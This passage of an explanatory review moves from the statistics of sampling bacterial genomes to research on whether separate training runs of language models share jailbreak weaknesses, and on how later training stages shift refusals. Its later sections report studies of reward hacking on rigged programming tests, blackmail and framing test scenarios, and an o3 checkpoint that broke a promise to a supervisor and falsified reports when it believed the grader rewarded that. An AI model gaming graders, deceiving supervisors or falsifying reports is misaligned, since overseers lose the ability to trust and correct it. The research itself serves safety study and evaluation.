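The rule applies to one trait at a time. If a species has 100 traits, each in 5% of its strains, a survey of 59 strains will miss about five of them on average. The same calculation explains the shape of the accumulation curve. A gene carried by a share p of strains has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of appearing among N random genomes, and adding up these probabilities for every gene gives the expected number of genes found. Core genes all appear in the first genome or two, while rare genes appear one by one over hundreds of genomes. In Lee and Andam's collection, 86% of the genes occurred in fewer than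 15% of the genomes.

Finding a trait also takes far fewer samples than measuring how common it is. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* (Wohl, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formula for estimating a share p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d². A laboratory needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of detecting a variant that causes 2% of infections, but about 3,000 to establish that the share lies between 1.5% and 2.5%.

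### When the samples are not random

The detection rule assumes that every strain is equally likely to be sampled, that each draw is independent, that the population is much larger than the sample, and that the test always detects the trait when it is present. Laboratories often use a *convenience sample* instead, made up of isolates they already have or can easily get.

Convenience samples often contain groups of close relatives. If 59 isolates come from only ten outbreaks, and all the isolates from each outbreak are alike, the laboratory has effectively sampled ten strains. Its chance of missing a trait that 5% of strains carry is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, compared with about 5% for 59 independent samples.

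A biased sample can be worse than a small one, because collecting more from the same source doesn't correct the bias. If a dangerous strain circulates only in cattle, a laboratory that samples only hospital patients won't find it until people fall ill, no matter how many patients it tests.

Sometimes the bias makes a variant easier to find. Wohl and colleagues give the example of a virus variant that causes 2% of infections and produces more virus in each patient. Tests detect 97.5% of its infections, compared with 95% for other variants, and 80% of its positive samples are good enough to sequence, compared with 60%. The variant therefore makes up 2.7% of the usable samples, and 109 sequences are enough for a 95% chance of finding it. If the two sets of figures were swapped, making the variant harder to detect, it would take 203 sequences. A laboratory that ignores such differences will tend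 to be too confident that it can find the variants its procedures handle badly.

### Routine and targeted sampling

Surveillance programmes differ in where they get their samples. PulseNet, a network of American laboratories coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sequences bacteria from people with foodborne illness and looks for close matches that may point to a shared source. It aims to include laboratory-confirmed cases rather than a random sample of bacteria. This helps investigators find outbreaks but misses strains that make nobody ill enough to see a doctor. GenomeTrakr, coordinated by the Food and Drug Administration, covers part of that gap by sequencing bacteria from food and from places such as processing plants. Investigators can compare the two collections and sometimes trace a patient's strain to a factory. Neither collection can be used to estimate directly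 how common a gene is in the species.

*Sequencing of SARS-CoV-2*, from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), recommends combining two kinds of sampling for the virus that causes COVID-19. It advises countries to sequence a random selection of cases from hospitals and the community, to measure how common each variant is and to catch new ones early. It also recommends targeted sampling, for instance of cases linked to a region that has reported a worrying variant. ECDC later outlined a pilot scheme to sequence samples from travellers at selected transport hubs for eight weeks. The scheme covered arrivals from countries where the epidemic was worsening and sequencing was insufficient, starting with China.

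Targeted sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a variant causes 1% of infections overall but 10% among a particular group of travellers, a laboratory needs 29 samples from that group, instead of 299 from the whole population, for a 95% chance of detecting it. However, the variant's frequency among those travellers reveals little about its frequency in the country as a whole. Targeting also depends on guessing correctly where to look. Random sampling can find a variant that nobody suspected, although it needs more samples to find a rare one when the laboratory already knows where to look.

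Researchers can also choose strains for the trait they want to explain. Alouane, Rimbert and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Genomics of Eight Fusarium graminearum Strains with Contrasting Aggressiveness*, sequenced eight European strains of a fungus that attacks wheat, ranging from weakly to highly aggressive, and compared them with 12 genomes already available. Among the eight, the least aggressive strain had the most proteins found in no other genome (383), while the two most aggressive had 318 and 43. Unusual gene content was therefore a poor guide to aggressiveness, and choosing only the most genetically distinctive strains could have missed one of the two most aggressive.

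### Several colonies from one patient

A similar choice arises within a single patient. A laboratory typically spreads a sample on a plate, waits for colonies to grow, and sequences one of them. The cells in a colony usually descend from a single cell, so the result describes only one member of the patient's bacterial population. The gut bacteria study found one to three clusters of isolates per species in each person, so sequencing a single colony can miss up to two of a species' clusters.

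By the detection rule, if a second strain makes up 20% of the colonies, sequencing one colony will miss it four times out of five, and the laboratory must sequence 14 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Even colonies of the same strain can differ in ways that matter for treatment. Early studies of *E. coli* in individual hosts, which Guerra reviews, found that some resident strains persisted while new ones arrived and plasmids came and went quickly. Since plasmids often carry genes for antibiotic resistance, sequencing one colony may correctly identify the patient's main strain and still be misleading about which drugs will work.

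On a limited budget, sequencing more colonies per patient usually means sampling fewer patients. Suppose a laboratory can afford to sequence 60 colonies and is looking for a strain that 5% of patients carry, always as their only strain of that species. One colony from each of 60 patients misses the strain about 5% of the time. Ten colonies from each of six patients miss it 74% of the time, because the extra colonies from each patient mostly repeat the first. For a physician deciding how to treat one of those six patients, though, the ten colonies would be the better use of the money.

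## Do two training runs of the same recipe produce the same weaknesses?

Testing a second training run is worthwhile only if it differs from the first, just as sequencing ten colonies from one patient is worthwhile only if the colonies differ. Until October 2026, nobody seems to have checked whether models trained to refuse harmful requests have different weaknesses from run to run. But researchers had known for some years that two runs can get equal scores and still behave differently.

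### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers usually check a new model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training examples but aren't used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued that this check is insufficient because a training procedure can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. They call such a procedure *underspecified*. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, since many pairs of numbers solve it, such as 3 and 7 or 6 and 4. A neural network often has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples. Which setting training produces can depend on an arbitrary choice such as the seed.

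Differences between training runs matter once a model is given inputs unlike its training data. D'Amour and colleagues retrained systems for recognising images, reading medical scans, processing language and making predictions from health records, changing only arbitrary details. They then ran stress tests, which probe one kind of behaviour with specially designed inputs. In all four areas, models with equivalent scores on held-out data performed differently on the stress tests.

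Unrepresentative training data alone cannot explain this result. A flaw in shared data should make identically trained models fail in the same places, but often they did not. Jailbreak prompts are also a kind of stress test, so refusals might vary between runs in the same way.

For language models, testing the idea meant repeating the expensive pretraining stage. Sellam and colleagues published 25 pretraining runs of BERT, which others used to test it. Measures of social bias shifted with the pretraining seed, but on ordinary language tasks a new pretraining seed caused less disagreement than a new fine-tuning seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, a public family of text-generating models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It found training "largely stable", with some exceptions. Neither collection included a model trained to refuse, so neither could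 show whether a jailbreak that works on one run also works on another.

### An experiment with 150 models

Chang and colleagues built their experiment on DataDecide, a public collection from the Allen Institute for AI. Its 25 data recipes draw on five source datasets and differ in filtering, removal of duplicates and mixing. Each recipe has three full training runs with different seeds, and each run trained a model of one billion weights on 100 billion tokens.

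The team post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, roughly 111,000 of them about safety, followed by preference training. Each model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test sets 20 times, for a total of about 9.6 million responses.

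There were too many responses to read by hand, so the team used WildGuard, a language model built to recognise refusals. A prompt's success rate on a model is the share of coherent responses that WildGuard did not label as refusals, and the model's profile is the list of its 3,212 success rates. WildGuard made many mistakes, nearly all of them counting a response as compliant when it was not. In a sample that two of the authors labelled by hand, it counted 55% of responses as compliant, while they counted 30%. Correcting for this lowers the average success rate across the 150 models from 53% to 28%.

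Chang and colleagues compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 if two models' success rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A prompt that works half the time on average will often succeed 8 or 12 times out of 20, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1.

To remove this noise, the team first measured how well each model agreed with itself. They split its 20 responses per prompt into two sets of ten and computed the correlation h between the two resulting profiles. A standard formula converts this into the reliability ρ of the full set of 20:

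ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

They then divided the observed correlation r between models A and B by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

On the recipe the team studied most closely, reliabilities were around 0.945. Two models from the same run correlated at 0.930, and dividing by 0.945 gives a corrected correlation of 0.984. For two models from different runs, the correction raised the correlation from 0.767 to 0.811. As a check on the method, the team post-trained 12 models again with the same seeds, and the old and new versions had a corrected correlation of 0.9999.

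### Which prompts succeed

Averaged over all 25 recipes, the correlation between two models was 0.984 if they came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 if they came from different runs of the same recipe, and 0.779 if they came from different recipes. Changing the run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in every recipe. Every pair from the same run correlated at 0.966 or higher, and no pair from different runs of the same recipe correlated above 0.857.

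The recipe mattered less than the run, although Chang and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that it would matter at least as much. If a recipe corresponds to a species and a run to a strain, this is like finding that two strains of *E. coli* are hardly more alike than strains of two different species.

The recipes may have been too similar to show a large effect, since some were different filterings or mixtures of the same text. One kept only the top 3% of documents as ranked by a filter for educational value, and its models correlated with those of other recipes at only 0.647. A recipe that left out whole subjects might differ even more. The experiment shows that ordinary variations in filtering and mixing matter less than which run produced the model, but it doesn't show what a drastic change in the data would do.

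WildGuard's errors could also have exaggerated the difference between runs. Two models from the same run often write nearly the same response, so WildGuard may make the same mistake on both, which would make them look more alike than they are. To check, two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. By their labels, the correlation was still 0.156 higher for pairs from the same run than for pairs from different runs (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.294). WildGuard's labels for the same responses gave a difference of 0.203. These figures lack the noise correction and come from only 100 prompts, so they are better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

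A model's profile is distinctive enough to identify the run that produced it. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched the other 75 models to the references by their profiles. Every match was correct, and 98% were correct with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Identifying the recipe of a run that was not among the references was much harder. The method succeeded for 24 of 50 models, compared with about two expected from guessing.

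### Repeating a run from its own seed

The runs in these comparisons all had different seeds, so the seed might have determined each model's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues tested this by repeating one run twice with the same seed, data and settings. Both repeats had the same starting weights as the original and used the training data in the same order.

Models from the three runs that shared this seed had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same recipe, the average was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run. Repeating the seed therefore produced only about a sixth of the increase in correlation that came from sharing a run.

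The runs diverged almost immediately. In a short trial, the team compared three copies of the run after every update. After one update, nearly all the blocks of weights differed by a few parts in a million. After 100 updates, the difference was about 2%. One likely cause is that graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. At the end of training, the distance between the weights of the first repeat and those of the original was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds.

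Two more runs separated the effects of starting weights and data order, both of which the seed controls. One used the original run's starting weights with another run's data order, and the other did the reverse. Neither factor made a detectable difference on its own. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared either one and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

Even the small advantage of sharing the whole seed is uncertain, because it comes from one seed of one recipe. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, runs with the same seed were less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). An auditor would therefore need a copy of the weights to test the same model. Retraining from the published recipe and seed would produce a related but different model, probably not much closer to the original than one trained with a new seed.

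### How often prompts succeed

Correlation measures whether the same prompts tend to work on two models, and it ignores how often they work overall. If every success rate on one model were exactly half the rate on another, the two profiles would correlate perfectly, but the second model would be twice as easy to jailbreak. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the average success rate separately. They treated each model's average as a sum of four parts:

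average = overall mean + effect of recipe + effect of run + effect of post-training seed

If the three effects are independent, the variance of the averages is the sum of their variances, so each effect has a percentage share.

The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. A developer can therefore somewhat influence how often jailbreaks succeed by choosing a recipe, even though the recipe is a poor predictor of which ones will succeed. The differences were fairly modest. After correction for WildGuard's errors, the average success rate ranged from 25% to 35% across recipes, and from 21% to 36% across individual models.

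The ranking of the three influences is much less secure than the correlations. With only 25 recipes, the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. The ranking also depends on which model labels the responses. With Qwen3Guard in place of WildGuard, the recipe's share was 23% and the base model's was 49%. There is no strong reason to prefer the WildGuard result, because Qwen3Guard was right in about 60% of the disagreements checked by hand.

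By either set of labels, the run and the post-training seed together explain about half of the variance or more, so it is risky to judge a recipe by one model. Chang and colleagues compared one model from each of two recipes, and defined the safer recipe as the one with the lower average success rate over all six of its models. The model from the safer recipe had the higher success rate in 23.4% of comparisons.

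The base models differed much less in ordinary ability. The standard deviation between runs of one recipe was 0.6 percentage points for the average score on ten standard benchmarks and 2.7 points for the average jailbreak success rate. Even halved to allow for WildGuard's overcounting, the jailbreak figure is more than twice the benchmark figure. Refusals seem to vary more than skills from one run to the next, although averaging over ten benchmarks hides some of the variation in each.

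### What one run reveals about another

With a correlation of 0.811, a straight-line prediction from one model's profile explains about 66% of the variance in the other's (0.811 squared). A prediction from a model in the same run would explain about 97%. We can therefore learn a good deal about a second run of the same recipe by testing the first.

Chang and colleagues measured the overlap in several other ways.

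| Measure | Same run | Same recipe, different runs | Different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Success of one model's most effective tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | 99% | 93% | 92% |
| Chance that a prompt with a success rate of at least 90% on one model reaches 90% on the other | 75% | 61% | 59% |
| Chance that a lead of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates reverses on the other model | 2% | 25% | 27% |

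The second row is reassuring for anyone who has tested only one run. The 322 prompts that worked best on one model were only about 7% less effective on a model from another run. The team chose those prompts using half of the responses and measured them on the other half, so that lucky responses would not distort the comparison. An attacker who develops jailbreaks on one run can also expect most of the best ones to work on the next.

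The third row looks worse. On a typical model, about 700 of the prompts succeeded at least nine times in ten. About 425 of those also did so on a model from another run of the same recipe, along with some 270 others. The shared prompts make up 61% of either model's list but only 44% of the two lists combined. A tester who wanted to list every highly reliable jailbreak but had access to only one model would have missed the 270 or so that were highly reliable only on the other.

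But most of those 270 prompts would not have surprised the tester. A prompt can fall off the list because it succeeded 17 times out of 20 instead of 18, and even two models from the same run share only three-quarters of their lists. Only about seven of the 3,211 prompts in this comparison reversed completely between two runs of a recipe, succeeding at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other. The models mostly differed in how often a prompt succeeded, whereas the *E. coli* strains of 2011 either had the toxin gene or lacked it. WildGuard's errors may affect these results somewhat, since a failed prompt looks partly successful when WildGuard misclassifies a refusal as compliance.

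Rankings of attacks carried over less well. The test set included 91 attack templates, each of which a tester can combine with various harmful requests. The template with the highest success rate on one model also ranked first on another model from the same run in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the other model came from a different run of the recipe. The leader presumably changed in a third of pairs within a run because the top templates may be nearly tied and each template's score comes from between 5 and 24 prompts. Near-ties cannot explain all the changes between runs, because leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of comparisons between runs and in only 0.05% within a run. A developer who tests one checkpoint and then defends mainly against the attack that worked best may be preparing for the wrong attack in the next version.

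Much of the agreement between runs arises because some templates are strong against almost any model and some requests are easy for almost any model to refuse. For each model, Chang and colleagues estimated the strength of every template and the difficulty of every request, then subtracted both to see which combinations worked unexpectedly well or badly. These remainders correlated at 0.946 for models from the same run but at only 0.421 for models from different runs of a recipe. Testing one run is therefore a good way to find attacks that are strong in general, but a poor way to find the unusual combinations that work against a particular model from another run.

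### When the safety data change

All these comparisons held the post-training recipe fixed. Chang and colleagues also post-trained three of the base models again, replacing the safety examples with the same number from other public sources. The difference between runs reappeared, with models from the same run correlating at 0.966 and models from different runs at 0.788.

The team then compared models that came from the same run but had learned to refuse from different safety data. They had predicted a correlation above 0.811, which would have meant the run mattered more than the safety data, but they found 0.558. Changing the safety data had a larger effect on which prompts worked than changing the run did.

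Nearly all of the drop occurred on one of the two prompt sources, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on the other. The original safety data included examples from the same collection as the first source, and the replacement data did not, which may explain the larger drop there. The test covered only one recipe and one alternative set of safety data, but it limits the main finding to siblings with the same post-training, such as a model that a developer pretrains again and puts through the same safety process. A new release often changes both the pretraining and the safety process.

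### Larger models

The largest models in the experiment had one billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on one recipe with models of 150 million and 300 million weights to see whether size mattered. The gap between pairs from the same run and pairs from different runs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. When the team counted only harmful compliance, instead of every response that was not a refusal, the gap grew with size, from 0.064 to 0.114 to 0.165. Neither set of results is a sound basis for predicting the gap in models hundreds of times larger.

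The closest evidence from larger models is about skills. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models, each with seven billion weights, that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. On 11 of 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs was below one percentage point. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, the average score was 70.1% and the standard deviation was 0.2 points. The two exceptions were the benchmarks with the fewest questions, 100 and 164, where a few answers can noticeably change the score.

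These figures fit the small variation in ability among the one-billion-weight models, but they have two weaknesses as evidence about hazards. On several of the harder benchmarks, the models scored near zero or no better than guessing, which left little room for differences to appear. Models with similar total scores can also differ on individual questions. Two models that each score 70% could miss the same questions, or one could be right where the other is wrong on as many as 60% of them.

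Madaan and colleagues did not train their models to refuse, and they did not test them for dangerous skills or harmful tendencies. The ten models would suit a repeat of the jailbreak experiment because the runs that need the most computing are already done. Each took about 15,000 hours of processor time, according to Chang and colleagues.

Repeating the experiment on larger models might give a different result, because the small ones were so easy to jailbreak. Even after correction for WildGuard's errors, more than a quarter of the attempts succeeded, and many prompts worked on almost every model. If a better-defended model resisted all the generally strong attacks and failed only on a few unusual combinations, its siblings might share fewer of its weaknesses than a correlation of 0.811 suggests, since the small models shared unusual combinations least. Alternatively, more thorough safety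 training might close the same gaps in every run. Nobody has published a comparison that would distinguish between these possibilities.

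## How much do the later stages of training change a model's hazards?

In the jailbreak experiment, which prompts worked depended mainly on the pretraining run, and changing the post-training seed had little effect. But the experiment did not separately vary the data at the end of pretraining, and it stopped before reinforcement learning.

A later stage of training may push every run in the same direction, and then a late checkpoint from any run will show the change. If the result depends on chance instead, measuring how much it varies requires repeating the stage.

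### The last data before post-training

The text used to train a model just before fine-tuning can affect its refusals in a way that tests miss at first. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, the smallest OLMo 2 model, after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained six copies of it for another 500 million tokens each, using a different kind of text for each copy: general web pages, web pages chosen by another filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussions of how AI models should behave, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse, and the same preference training, which rewarded helpfulness.

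A branch can finish with a high refusal rate because it started high or because it lost little. Lu and colleagues separated these by measuring each branch before and after preference training:

loss = refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning − refusal rate after preference training

After supervised fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, averaged over three test sets and three post-training seeds. The two branches also scored similarly on general ability and instruction following, so a tester would have had no reason to prefer the safety branch. Preference training then lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 32.2 points, to about 57%, and the safety branch's by 24.0 points, to about 64%.

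Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The team trained both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web branch and only 6.1 in the safety branch.

The order of the training data mattered as well as its content. Two further branches were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On XSTest, one of the three test sets, refusal fell by 34.8 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 50.7 points in the branch trained on it first. The second drop was about as large as that of the branch trained only on general web pages (51.9). An auditor who knew the corpus's contents but not their order could not have told the two orderings apart.

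The subject of the training text was also an imperfect predictor of its effect. The discussions of AI behaviour contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, but training on them gave no consistent protection. The synthetic educational text had no obvious connection with safety, yet the branch trained on it ended with a refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's.

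Lu and colleagues found that the effect faded when the final window was a smaller share of training. At 49 billion tokens, the extra 500 million were about 1% of the earlier training, and the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal (on test sets that still included some prompts from the safety text). At 504 billion tokens it preserved 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds, and at 4 trillion it preserved about 0.5. If the effect depends on the share, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text for the full effect, but the team's safety corpus had only 219 million distinct tokens.

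The three seeds repeated the post-training but not the final window, so chance variation in that window could explain part of the gap between branches. Two checks make that less likely. A rebuilt safety branch, trained on the safety corpus only once, lost only slightly more refusal than the original. In the same comparison on a Pythia model, the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch lost 10.5.

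It is less clear that the safety branch was much less hazardous, because it also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier's harmfulness scores for the answers differed at most weakly between the branches.

### From stage to stage in Olmo 3

Lu and colleagues used preference data that did not target safety, so weaker refusals are not surprising. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on Olmo 3, a family that people actually use. They tested 12 of the published versions with seven billion weights. They gave each version harmful requests from two public test sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had another language model judge whether the answer gave substantive help.

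| Version of Olmo 3 | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Instruct answers directly, while Think reasons at length first. In both, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the unsafe answers, and preference training then brought some of them back. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate again on SORRY-Bench, but the final Instruct model was no safer than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. On AILuminate, it gave twice as many unsafe answers as it had at that earlier stage. A developer who judged the release by testing Instruct after supervised fine-tuning would have been too optimistic.

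The experimental versions, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, varied far more. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of requests, the one trained on mathematics to 35.1%, and the one trained on general tasks to 55.7%. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model safer or more dangerous than its starting point, depending on the tasks.

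These figures cannot separate the effect of a stage from random variation between runs, because each version is a single model and the team collected only one answer per prompt. Still, the fall from 39.0% to 3.0% is far too large to be chance. The rise from 3.0% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench is only about one answer in a hundred, and another run of the same recipe might easily reverse it. The increase during preference training is more believable, because it occurred in both Instruct and Think, and it agrees with what Lu and colleagues found in a different model.

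### Repeated runs of reinforcement learning

Chance probably affects reinforcement learning more than pretraining. Two pretraining runs of the same recipe use the same text. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, which are partly random, so two runs that start from identical weights soon learn from different examples.

Small differences can also grow, because a reward can reinforce only what the model has tried. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a mathematical study of how a model's starting state shapes reinforcement learning, calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer". Suppose each update multiplies the odds that a model uses some trick by 1.5. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, the model will use the trick about 94% of the time after 24 updates. If they start at 1 to 100,000, the figure will be only about 14%. After 40 updates,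 both figures will be above 99%. A difference too small to notice at the start can therefore seem decisive midway through training and nearly disappear by the end.

Few researchers have repeated reinforcement learning often enough to measure such differences in a hazard. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did so on a small scale with Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-weight model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to earn the reward, for example by making the program quit before the tests ran. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Earlier work had shown that models that learn to reward hack can also start to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming.

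Jose and Stastny measured the wider misbehaviour by averaging ten scores. Eight were ratings of the model's conduct in simulated conversations. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking the law.

The team compared five runs that started from the ordinary model with four that started from a version that had first been trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. The documents were meant to stop cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour, but they seem to have backfired. The ordinary runs ended with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, and the runs with the documents between 0.37 and 0.55.

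Within each group, the highest score was nearly one and a half times the lowest, even though the starting model, tasks and settings were the same. Some of that spread is measurement noise. A researcher who had trained only one model of each kind would have found the right direction of the effect with any pair of runs, but could have estimated its size as anything from 0.01 to 0.30.

Jose and Stastny therefore treated the run, rather than the test question, as the unit in their statistical test. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of five and four, and only one puts the four highest scores together. If the documents had made no difference, that division would come up by chance once in 126 times, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with this few runs. More test questions would measure these nine models more precisely but wouldn't show how a tenth would score.

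A second example shows that a single run can give a clear but misleading result. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model that can reason in writing before it answers, to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. They wanted to know how much its decisions depended on the content of that reasoning. That dependence matters to an auditor who reads a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing, though it is not a hazard in itself.

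Researchers cut a model's reasoning off halfway and recorded how often its decision changed, then repeated the test with the reasoning replaced by meaningless filler of the same length. If the content of the reasoning matters, filler should change more decisions than cutting does. Before reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 points.

Mendi and Bent then ran reinforcement learning three times, with the same reward for correct decisions but different seeds. The gaps were 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points, each statistically significant across the individual decisions. A team with only the third run would have reported that the model still relied on its reasoning about as much as before. A team with only the second would have reported that half of the model's own reasoning was a worse guide to its final decision than filler. Either report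 would have been accurate for the model tested but a poor description of the training method.

Another reward, which gave a bonus when decisions depended on the reasoning, produced gaps of 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points. The average was 8.4, against 2.9 for the first reward. But runs with the first reward differed from one another by as much as 18 points, so Mendi and Bent were right not to call the bonus a success.

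### Four checkpoints of o3

Repeated runs are too expensive for most work on large models, but a developer can test several checkpoints of one run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was for capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the publicly released o3.

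The team wanted to know whether the model was learning to seek high scores from its *grader*, the automated process that evaluates its work in training. They call this tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark and colleagues got around this by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI leaders who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference. The team then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

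gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

where R₁ is the share of programs that used double quotation marks when the grader supposedly preferred them, and R₂ is the share when the leaders did. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure from shrinking just because a habit was already close to 0% or 100%.

The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, OpenAI's leaders, users, and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones in every pairing that included the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

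The pattern found with quotation marks, which are harmless, also appeared with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish the work without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

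The trend was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but smaller and less certain on two other tasks, including a set of realistic programming exercises. The method could partly explain the weaker results, since the models did not always recall the documents when they were relevant. The team also had to revise the documents many times before the results became reliable, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the documents had not worked.

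A more basic limit is that all four checkpoints came from one run. Like isolates from one patient, they cannot show whether another run would develop in the same way. OpenAI had also found that explicit reasoning about graders increased during this run, but that does not show whether it would increase in others.

Better support comes from two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had separately trained to cheat on programming tests. Højmark and colleagues compared both with the original models on one feature of coding style. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese one. Both changes were in the same direction as in o3, though their sizes were very different. Training that rewards cheating is also a harsher test than an ordinary training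 run.

### Trends and accidents

There is a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking to increase in most large runs. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

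Suppose a training run includes 100,000 practice attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn rewards in 10,000 attempts if there are ten kinds, but in only 100 if there are a thousand. The habit of working out what the grader wants can earn rewards in all 100,000 attempts either way, so its advantage over narrow tricks grows as training becomes more varied.

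*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier, simpler toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. The boundary beyond which this happens is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires variety to increase by roughly the same factor.

If this is right, testing one late checkpoint should reveal reward-seeking, because the pressure towards it comes from the training recipe rather than from a chance discovery. The o3 results fit this prediction, although one run cannot confirm it. The loss of refusals during preference training also looks like a trend, since it appeared in every branch that Lu and colleagues trained and in both branches of Olmo 3. In these cases, testing an early checkpoint is a poor substitute for testing a late one.

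Narrow tricks are more likely to vary by chance between runs, because a model has to find a trick before training can reinforce it. The size of an effect can also vary between runs even when its direction does not. Jose and Stastny provide the most useful evidence here, because they followed several runs from start to finish. Misalignment rose when a run began to cheat and, in the runs given the documents, levelled off once cheating was nearly universal. It did not rise this way in runs that never learned to cheat. A test partway through could have given very different results for two runs of the same recipe, depending on which had started cheating first. A test at the end of any run that had learned to cheat would have found the problem, but several runs would have been needed to learn how severe it could become.

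## How far do fine-tunes and sister models depart from the model that was tested?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people keep training it, often without repeating the developer's safety tests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a policy paper, argues that a safety evaluation of the parent does not transfer to its derivatives, and that the gap widens with each generation. Experiments on refusals largely support the first claim, although derivatives vary widely in how much they change, and some refuse more than their parent. The second claim has less support because most experiments compare a parent only with its direct derivatives.

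### Harmless fine-tuning

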